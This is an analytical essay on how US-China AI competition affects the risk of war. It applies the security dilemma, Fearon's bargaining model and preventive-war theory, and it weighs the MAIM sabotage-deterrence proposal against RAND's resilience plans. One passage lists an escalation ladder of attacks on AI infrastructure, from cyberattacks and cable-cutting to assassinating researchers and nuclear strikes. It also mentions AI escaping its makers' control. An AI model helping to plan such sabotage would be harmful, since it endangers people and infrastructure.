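# How AI arms races between states affect the likelihood of armed conflict

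## What an AI race is and why states go to war

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up military power, each partly in response to the other. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Since the mid-2010s, officials, researchers and journalists have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly with the United States and China in mind. Some fear that competition over AI will make war between the two more likely, while others think an American lead would deter war. Scholars have not settled whether arms races in general lead to war. AI is also an unusual object for an arms race because it is not itself a weapon. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) compares it with electricity and the internal combustion engine,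 which are used in weapons but also across the civilian economy.

### Models, chips and weapons

The phrase "AI race" refers to competition over the most capable models, the chips that run them, and the military use of AI. A state can be ahead in one of these areas and behind in another.

Private companies run the contest over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Its furthest goals are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond them. Some writers believe that the first state to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals, even nuclear-armed ones. American companies are generally thought to be ahead, but the size of their lead depends a lot on what one counts. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*,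 an essay from a Washington think tank, argues that one can pick statistics to support any story, though on balance they favour the United States. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, assumed a gap of 6 to 12 months between the leading American and Chinese laboratories.

Leads in AI models also tend to shrink as competitors learn from or copy them. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson 2026) gives the example of o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in the same way. Apparently, much of what competitors needed was to know that the approach worked. Competitors can also train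 a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this to its models, through more than 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The American lead is clearest in chips and computing power. Scharre calls it massive and attributes it partly to the chip designer Nvidia and to choke points in the equipment and software that chipmakers need. The US government restricts exports of advanced chips to China but has repeatedly loosened the rules, for instance by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI processor. Those sales were still going ahead under licence in late November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Arbel and Tokson expect the eventual bottlenecks to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, and they think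 China may have the edge in those areas.

This contest is more directly tied than the other two to a place where war could break out. Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

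Military use means AI in weapons, intelligence and command. In January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force, according to Peter Quaranto's essay for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame. In April the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that works on drones and other autonomous systems. The office had received $225.9 million the year before, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Congress may not approve the full amount, and only $1 billion of it is in the Pentagon's base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The office had absorbed Replicator, a drone programme that the Pentagon announced in 2023 to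 counter China and that was struggling by 2025, according to Defense One (2026).

Fewer figures are available for China. Quaranto mentions a 2025 exercise at which the Chinese military showed four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. Scharre thinks it is unclear who is ahead in military use. He also makes a good case that the gap between the two countries' laboratories may hardly matter here, because a one-year lead at the frontier gives the US military no battlefield advantage if it is five or ten years behind the frontier in adopting AI. The advantage depends on which military works out how to use the technology.

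The United States and China were talking as well as competing in late 2026. At a White House summit in September, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and described a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He also said they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither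 government put this in a written statement (VOA), and an oral understanding is a fairly weak restraint because it has no definitions or means of checking it.

### The dispute over whether it is a race

American officials mostly take the race for granted. On 14 September 2026 Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a message that dismissed warnings about AI as a conspiracy. A day earlier the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had argued that hasty regulation would mean losing the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there had to be killer robots, he would prefer American ones. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports all three remarks. The Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, has also warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. Such views date back to at least 2021, when a national commission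 under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and cited China's plans as a reason for concern. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the commission's role.

Scharre objects that the competition doesn't meet the definition of an arms race that scholars use. He uses the definition of the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 reserved the term for states of roughly comparable strength, with closely entangled foreign and defence policies, whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation normal, while in arms races it exceeded 10 percent and sometimes reached 20 to 25 percent. The United States and China arguably meet the first two conditions, but Scharre considers spending on military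 AI too low to meet the third. He cited an estimate of $5 billion for American military AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In the later interview he put the share at about 1 percent and concluded that AI was "not even a priority". He prefers to call the rivalry an adoption competition.

The 2026 budget request weakens this argument. It includes $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, about 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion total, and that total is 42 percent above the current year's budget, well past Wallace's threshold. The comparison with Scharre's figures is loose, however, because the new money would buy drones and logistics as well as AI. Congress may also refuse the request. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD plans largest ever investment drones anti drone weapons* (2026), the Pentagon wanted $350 billion of the total to come through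 reconciliation, a special budget procedure outside the yearly appropriations. Wallace's test also requires both states to raise spending sharply because of each other, which one American request cannot establish. Scharre's 2021 verdict therefore no longer seems to follow from the size of the American budget alone.

Rendall and colleagues accept that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous but question whether China is in one. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says claims of such a race come almost entirely from "US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry, which has a stake in light regulation. They also argue that a US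 government determined to win at all costs would be unlikely to sell H200 chips to its rival.

This is reasonable evidence about China's declared policy but much weaker evidence about its intentions, since a secret Chinese programme would look the same from outside. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does "in public", and add that China might start racing if it came to believe the American story.

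Chinese officials and state media tend to reject the term "AI race" but also decline to slow down, even though slowing down would show that the term is wrong. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an opinion piece in the state magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without their rivalry becoming a permanent confrontation. A Carnegie Endowment researcher told CBS News that the Chinese government regards calls for a slower pace as an American attempt to secure technological dominance.

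Arbel and Tokson criticize the race metaphor because AI development has no finish line, unlike the space race, which had the Moon landing. Knowledge also leaks, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson argue that a state could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to cripple its competitor, whether by conquering it, destroying its capacity for AI research or threatening it with annihilation. If officials mean this by winning, they are describing a war or the threat of one.

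Whether an AI race has a finish line depends mainly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If the gains compound quickly enough, a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive advantage. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to prevent this. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and think the work AI coding agents already do may be an early stage of recursive self-improvement. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects essays by specialists who debated whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Whether the contest counts as an arms race probably matters less for the risk of war than what each government believes, because a state that thinks its rival is about to gain enormous power will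 act on that belief.

### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, international relations theory's standard account of how such beliefs reinforce each other. Many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Suppose one state automates its air defences because it fears a surprise attack. Its rival sees faster, more capable forces but cannot tell that fear motivated the change. The rival automates too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

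Making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, as another political scientist, Charles Glaser, has pointed out. It may deter the rival from attacking. Any harm comes from how the rival responds. If it arms in turn, both states may end up where they began but poorer, or with a kind of warfare that is worse for everyone. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly out of fear of French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much. Scharre sees a similar danger in the speed of military decisions. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly. A military may feel that it has to do the same to keep up, even if it dislikes the idea.

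People disagree about whether arming makes war more likely. On the spiral view, the rival is mainly afraid, so arming frightens it further, and each round of building makes both sides readier to believe the worst of each other. On the deterrence view, the rival is mainly ambitious and will attack if it expects to win, so arming keeps the peace and restraint invites aggression. Buying drones could therefore be a mistake against a frightened rival but a sensible precaution against an ambitious one. A state can seldom tell which kind of rival it faces by observation alone, because an ambitious state has good reason to pose as a frightened one.

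Glaser thinks arming can be the best choice even for a state that wants only security, if attack is easier than defence, if the state is declining and faces a rising one, or if new technology makes its existing weapons obsolete. AI could plausibly produce any of these conditions. Ukraine has already sunk and damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with explosive drone boats that, by Scharre's figures, cost it a few tens of millions.

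Both views have advocates in the debate over AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Arbel and Tokson reply that talk of a race helps to create one, because each side sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and each new round of investment as further evidence. An exchange in September 2026 fits their description fairly well. Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called for democracies to keep their AI lead over autocracies as large as possible so that they would have room to slow down. China's Foreign Ministry took this proposal for caution as a plan to stay ahead and complained about "narratives of threat".

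In an essay that CBS News quotes, Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Reassurance is then useless, and only an agreement with checks and penalties could help. In the milder form of the security dilemma, each side would gladly hold back if it could be sure the other would too, so reassurance can work. Which description is correct depends on how much a state would gain by racing ahead of a rival that had stopped, and that depends in part on whether a lead in AI would last.

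### Why war is a puzzle

The security dilemma explains why states arm but not why they fight, since two heavily armed and suspicious states can still strike a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to do so. War destroys lives and wealth, so whatever the outcome, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it in advance.

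Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a territory or control of a chip supply. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 0.1 from the war, whoever wins.

- A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting.
- B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting.

A therefore prefers any peaceful share above 0.5. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.3, which means any deal that gives A less than 0.7. Both sides prefer a settlement to war if A's share is between 0.5 and 0.7, which is the bargaining range. Its width, 0.2, equals the two sides' combined costs of war, because that is what they save by not fighting. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *a* and *b*, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. The range exists as long as war has any cost, provided that the two sides agree on the odds, can divide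 the stake and care about the average outcome rather than seeking risk.

In the same example, suppose that better AI raises A's chance of winning from 60 to 80 percent. The range of bargains both prefer to war moves to between 0.7 and 0.9. If A currently holds 0.6, it can now credibly threaten to fight for more, but B would rather concede than fight, so a new bargain is available. Even a large shift in power changes who gets what without causing a war, unless something prevents the two from adjusting the terms.

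If machines replaced soldiers and cut what each side would lose by fighting from 0.1 to 0.02, the range of acceptable deals at the original odds would shrink to between 0.58 and 0.62. A deal would still be possible, but a small error about the odds could lead one side to demand something outside that range. Scharre doubts that machines will reduce the losses from war in this way. He notes that the inventor of the Gatling gun, a forerunner of the machine gun, hoped that it would put fewer soldiers on the battlefield. Scharre expects that people will still have to suffer and die before governments agree to end a war.

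Fearon and later writers name several ways in which bargaining fails although a range seems to exist:

- Private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and its rival does not, can lead one side to demand more than the other will give, since both have reasons to bluff.
- A commitment problem arises when one side will later have the power and the motive to break the deal, so that the other may prefer a preventive attack now, before its rival grows stronger.
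- A first-strike advantage, the gain in the chance of winning that comes from attacking first instead of second, can be so large that no settlement is as attractive as striking.
- An indivisible stake leaves nothing to split, though such stakes are rare in practice and one side can often compensate the other in a different currency.
- Leaders may go to war when they collect the political gains and other people bear the costs.

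The slogan that whoever wins AI wins implies that the stake is indivisible. If Arbel and Tokson are right that AI knowledge leaks and that no lead lasts, the benefits are divisible and this obstacle to a peaceful bargain mostly disappears. AI might also remove some of the other obstacles. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help states monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments, although they expect a race to work against such cooperation.

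Political scientists have criticized Fearon's model for treating each state as a single calculating actor and for assuming that two sides with the same information will agree on each side's chances of winning. Jonathan Kirshner has objected to the second assumption, pointing out that sports commentators all see the same statistics and still predict different winners. Erik Gartzke has argued that the model gives necessary but not sufficient conditions for war. That makes it useful for asking whether an AI race raises the odds of war, but much less useful for predicting whether a particular crisis over Taiwan or a data centre would lead to war.

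## Theory of preventive attack on a rival's AI programme

An AI race seems more likely to create a commitment problem than any other obstacle to a peaceful bargain. In a 1995 article, Fearon worked out how large the expected shift in power must be before a state that is falling behind attacks because of this problem.

### When a declining state attacks

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 every year. Both value a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff this year, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. One state is declining. If it fights now, it has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the winner keeps the entire stream. War reduces its payoff by *c* whether it wins or loses, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − *c*, or 5 − *c*.

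If the declining state waits, it can get at most the whole stake this year, worth 1. From next year on, the rising state will offer it only what it could then get by fighting, since that is enough to prevent a war. The choice between attacking now and waiting therefore depends on what the declining state expects from next year on.

- If its chance of winning falls to 45 percent, fighting next year would be worth 4.5 − *c*. Waiting can therefore be worth 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − *c*) = 5.05 − 0.9*c*. This is more than 5 − *c* however much the war costs, so the declining state never attacks.
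- If its chance falls to 20 percent, fighting next year would be worth 2 − *c*. When war costs more than 2, the declining state would sooner give in next year and get nothing, so waiting is worth only this year's 1. It attacks now if 5 − *c* is more than 1, meaning that war costs it less than 4. (It also attacks when war costs less than 2.)
- If it expects the rival to dominate it from next year, and values that future at −20, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17. It attacks if 5 − *c* is more than −17, so it accepts any cost below 22.

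In general, let the declining state's chance of winning be *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from next year, and let *δ* be the discount factor. As long as it would still be willing to fight next year, it attacks now if

*p*₁ − *δp*₂ − (1 − *δ*) > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

This is Fearon's condition, written from the declining state's point of view. The right-hand side is never negative, so a small decline does not lead to war even if war would do almost no harm. With the numbers above, the declining state's chance of winning has to fall below about 44 percent for the decline to lead to war.

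These results depend on some strong assumptions. The rising state can hand over at most this year's stake, so it cannot compensate its rival in advance for its later behaviour. If it could give up something lasting, such as territory, it could compensate its rival for a larger fall in power. In the model, the shift in power also happens by itself, whereas states build advanced AI on purpose. Two states could in principle bargain over AI development if each could check what the other was doing.

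The usual assumption is that a defeated state gets no less than zero, which limits how destructive a war a decline can justify. In the example, the limit of 4 applies to any fall to 40 percent or lower, even to no chance at all, because a state that already expects nothing has nothing more to lose. So no decline would justify a war that did the state damage worth more than 40 percent of the whole stake. Only the prospect of something worse than losing the stake, such as the end of the regime or of the state, could justify the kind of war that nuclear powers can fight. The argument for expecting preventive war over AI therefore depends heavily on the belief that the leader would dominate everyone else, not merely become stronger.

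The speed of the decline also matters. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by 5 points a year, from 50 percent to zero over a decade, it would never attack, because each year's concession could cover that year's loss. If the same fall happened in a single year, it would attack at any cost below 4. Even a gradual decline can lead to war if it ends in domination. A state with only a 5 percent chance of winning that expected to be dominated the following year would still attack at any cost below 17.5.

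The model also assumes that victory has permanent effects, but an attack on an AI programme might only delay it. If sabotage postponed domination by one year and the rising state conceded the whole stake in the meantime, the declining state's future would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × (−20) = −14.3, which is 2.7 better than doing nothing. The declining state would therefore risk losses of up to 2.7 for that delay, compared with 22 for a lasting victory. A state that could repeat the sabotage with small losses might still find it worthwhile, but it would have little reason to start a large war for one extra year.

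### Applying the theory to AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when AGI might produce pressures of this kind. Both work at RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US military, which later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They set aside the question of whether AGI is technically near and consider the political consequences if it is. Their framework has four variables, and each corresponds roughly to something in the example:

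- the characteristics of the expected shift in power, which determine how far the declining state's chances fall and how quickly;
- the effectiveness of the available preventive strategies, comparable to the 50 percent chance that fighting now succeeds;
- the costs of those strategies, including retaliation;
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, where conflict includes extreme demands that the rival might make once it is stronger. This decides whether the declining state expects to get nothing or to end up at −20.

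Research quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter finds that the odds of preventive attack are highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for whoever gets there first (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). These beliefs affect the odds whether or not they are true.

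In the example, if the declining state is unsure whether domination will follow and otherwise expects to get nothing, the cost it will accept rises with the chance it gives to domination. A leader who put that chance at 10 percent would accept a cost of up to 5.8, and one who put it at 50 percent would accept up to 13. Clark points out that advisers who tell leaders AI may transform the world could make them readier to attack, although keeping leaders ignorant is not an attractive policy either. He also thinks that AI would be safer if it spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because states that were behind would feel they had time to catch up.

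Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but they thought a preventive war more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leading state may therefore be the more likely attacker. Fearon's condition suggests a reason. A state with a 90 percent chance of winning already commands most of the stake, so its rival has little to offer it in return for not attacking. In the example, such a state would consider attacking if it expected its chance to drop below about 89 percent, and if it expected a drop to 80 percent or lower, it would accept losses of up to 8 from the war. A country with a monopoly on AGI might well be in this position as its rival caught up.

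"Low" is a qualitative judgement about scenarios, not a statistical estimate. Its basis is fairly clear, since several conditions must hold together before leaders would attack, or "roll the iron dice", as the study puts it. They would have to expect a decisive and irreversible shift, believe that the rival was committed to destroying them, think that force could prevent it, and expect to avoid a general war that would destroy them anyway. Doubt about any of these makes an attack less attractive.

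The abstract of a RAND study, which an Argentine defence university reposted under the Spanish title *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, describes two possible effects of uncertainty about AGI. The uncertainty could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it could discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing they cannot see.

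"Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", a chapter in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, takes a more pessimistic view. It lists wars to stop a rival's AI among the crises that fierce competition makes more likely. (The chapter calls these wars pre-emptive, as many writers on AI do, but "preventive" is more accurate because the attacker would be acting against a future threat.) It argues that the Cold War became fairly stable only after the superpowers had spent years developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction, investing in diplomacy and building channels between their militaries. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and governments might have to make decisions before they had developed anything comparable. This is a reasonable concern, but it is mainly about how well leaders would handle a sudden shift, and people dispute how likely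 such a shift is.

### Why a reason to race is also a reason to attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use similar logic against people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman start from the racing advocates' claim that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, without endorsing it, and ask what else would follow if it were true.

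In this account, the case for racing depends on two premises: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The advantage would be decisive only if military capability jumped too quickly for other states to keep pace and the new weapons could defeat existing deterrents, including nuclear ones. If both premises hold, China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence, and the concern for survival that leads the United States to race would lead them to consider attacking first.

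Katzke and Futerman consider three cases in which a rival might not attack a US superintelligence project. First, the rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but this contradicts the premise that states are well informed. Second, the project might stay secret, which they consider practically impossible given the scale of the data centres. Third, the rival might believe that it could win the race itself. It would then have less reason to attack, but the United States could not be sure of winning. The third case is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead before negotiating, because a bigger lead gives the rival less hope of winning and therefore more reason to attack before negotiations start.

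Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might attack data centres in the United States even though the United States has nuclear weapons. They accept that full-scale retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as letting the United States finish its AI programme, but say the attacker might expect a limited strike to lead only to a limited war, since neither side would want a nuclear exchange. The attacker could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip plants, and having non-nuclear options might make it more willing to act.

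The risk of preventive attack is a good objection to the argument for racing. Someone who claims that superintelligence would make America unchallengeable can't easily claim that China would do nothing to stop it. But superintelligence might not have that effect, and China might not act. If superintelligence arrives gradually, or cannot defeat nuclear deterrents, America has less reason to race and China has less reason to attack. An advocate of racing could also accept the risk of attack and reply that losing to China would be worse.

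Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. In the prisoner's dilemma that Capri described, by contrast, racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman's classification depends on the winner also being in danger, because it could lose control of its AI or see power become concentrated at home. A government that did not believe in these dangers would still face a prisoner's dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of game models for RAND, Root (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion. The conditions for cooperation can appear when the models include cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend).

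### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could keep the peace. It introduced mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically disabling data centres.

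*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would act against the leading state's AI programme because their survival could be threatened either by that state, if it controlled a superintelligence, or by the AI itself, if the state lost control. The leading state can foresee that a rush to build superintelligence would provoke a crippling response, so it has no reason to attempt one. The threat should therefore slow the leader down without anyone having to carry it out, at least if both sides are well informed.

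The proposal is easy to misread because it combines a forecast with a recommendation. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the two in his essay *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The forecast is that great powers already face this situation by default. The recommendation is that they should make it more stable, because the safest available path to superintelligence is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage.

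Delaney also sets out a ladder of possible attacks, drawing partly on the original proposal and partly on his own thinking. In order of severity, China could use:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
- sabotage that nobody can trace to it, for instance by hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections;
- repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers;
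- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid;
- small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure;
- a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continental United States.

States already carry out cyberattacks on each other without going to war, while missile strikes on American soil would almost certainly count as war. MAIM could therefore involve much sabotage without any armed conflict. The danger is that a state finds milder measures ineffective and escalates. The roles could also be reversed. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it has little chance of competing in AI.

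### Whether the threat is credible

Much of the criticism has come from RAND. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, responded to the proposal soon after it appeared, and Mazarr restated their objections in a later essay (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since replied to critics in print. Delaney draws on both sides and adds his own points, so the counterarguments he lists are not necessarily those of MAIM's inventors.

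The most practical objection to a preventive attack is that there are too many targets. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney notes, however, that computing power is still very concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage. Even a partial attack could give China time to catch up by making the United States spend money and effort on protection. China could also leave the US military unable to trust its own AI by hiding malicious code in an American model, or merely claiming to have done so.

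I find neither side's case complete. The total number of sites matters less than how many a frontier project cannot do without, and that may change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) expect better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites to eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. They support deterrence as one way to discourage a race, but think it could only slow AI, not halt it permanently. They also warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which they call dangerously unstable.

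Observing a rival's progress is also difficult. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about the other side's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney expects China to follow American work closely, because it has capable spies and American laboratories probably can't keep them out. But he concedes that stealing technical details is much easier than predicting what an unprecedented technology will do. He also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could fail to see the danger until it was too late to make threats.

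Even a well-informed state would find it hard to decide when to act, because an AI programme grows more capable gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a distinct event. The United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. The usual proposed red line, recursive self-improvement, is also vague. Rendall and colleagues suspect that it has already begun with today's coding agents. If so, a rival that had chosen this red line would struggle to tell whether developers had crossed it.

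Delaney argues that an unclear line can still deter. Russia can't be sure what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but the possibility probably makes it more cautious. Delaney also argues that the attacker can show where its limits are by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which leaves time to negotiate. Both arguments are plausible for mild sabotage but less convincing for missile strikes, where misjudging a red line would mean a war between nuclear powers. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, resulting in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

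Mazarr also argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes can then prevent the strike. Each side would therefore have an incentive to hurry through the period of danger, although the threat of sabotage is supposed to slow both down.

The risk of nuclear retaliation is probably the biggest reason to doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack. China might reasonably expect fierce retaliation for strikes on American soil, particularly if Washington had publicly promised it, and nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. The risk a state would accept depends heavily on whether it fears domination. Suppose the attacker would lose 100 in a nuclear war, ten times the value of the whole stake, and would lose nothing else by attacking. A state that expected domination would accept up to a 22 percent chance that its attack led to nuclear war,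 compared with up to 4 percent for a state that expected only to lose the stake. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that nuclear weapons would deter most preventive attacks without ruling out an attack by a desperate state.

How desperate China would be depends partly on whether superintelligence could defeat China's nuclear forces, which Delaney thinks would be very difficult. It also depends on how China expects the United States to behave afterwards. Even if Washington could remove the Chinese government, it might decide that doing so was not worth it. The United States could promise restraint, but a promise made before it gained such power would be hard to enforce later. Delaney suggests building the promise into the AI itself, by instructing American models never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a model without that rule. This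 would address the commitment problem if China could verify it, but he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect superintelligence to leave it almost powerless if the United States alone has it. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM is correct as a forecast. The same estimates imply roughly a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This outcome might not lead to war, because the attacks might be purely digital and the United States might move its work to better-protected sites. Even so, the estimate is much more pessimistic than the low probability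 of war that Burdette and Demelash found. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and he treats the three steps as largely independent, although he acknowledges that China's willingness to attack depends on how it expects the United States to respond.

### Resilience in place of threats

Mazarr also argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Mutual assured destruction was stable because each side kept forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. MAIM instead rests on a standing threat to strike first. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI progress and risks, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all make its AI infrastructure and society hard to cripple. It would disperse, conceal,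 harden and duplicate its computing sites, and prepare for attacks on power, water and other essential services.

Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will come in "a thousand incremental steps" and unevenly across fields. Biology and strategic decisions may be too complex for raw intelligence to bring quick results, and discoveries still need testing and manufacture. In Fearon's terms, he expects many falls of a few points rather than a single fall to 20 percent. He adds that neither government currently seems to expect a sudden moment of defeat, and that Chinese experts, by most reports, see the competition as gradual and care as much about applying AI as about having the best model. MAIM would have little to deter if he is right about the pace. A sudden advance, however, would strain the pledges of restraint he proposes just when they mattered most, which he partly accepts by describing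 resilience as a shock absorber.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) offer a related plan from RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to be able to survive whatever course AI takes, rather than to win or slow the race, with a more resilient AI industry and the means to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled forces as they appear. Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attacker could not stop AGI development by hitting a few critical sites.

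RAND's proposals and MAIM therefore lead to opposite advice about data centres. For sabotage to work as a deterrent, data centres have to stay vulnerable. According to Delaney, this might include building them far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and deliberately stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could observe the work inside. In Fearon's model, hardening data centres makes preventive war less attractive because an attack is less likely to succeed. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a rival that can no longer easily sabotage a project may conclude that it must choose between a missile strike and submission.

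Hardening also takes years, and a rival can watch it happen. If a state believed that the completion of the new sites would end its last chance to stop an American superintelligence, it would have a reason to attack before then. The danger would be smaller if the United States hardened its sites early, while few people in Beijing expected superintelligence soon, and if it offered a way to check that it was not preparing a rapid bid for dominance. Delaney recommends research on such verification whichever strategy a government prefers, since both a joint slowdown and stable deterrence would need it.

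## Theory of war under uncertainty about a rival's AI

The theory of preventive attack assumes that each state knows how strong both states are now and how strong they will be next year. In an AI race, neither state can be sure of these things. Private information can lead to war even if nobody expects the balance of power to shift.

### Bargaining with a rival of unknown strength

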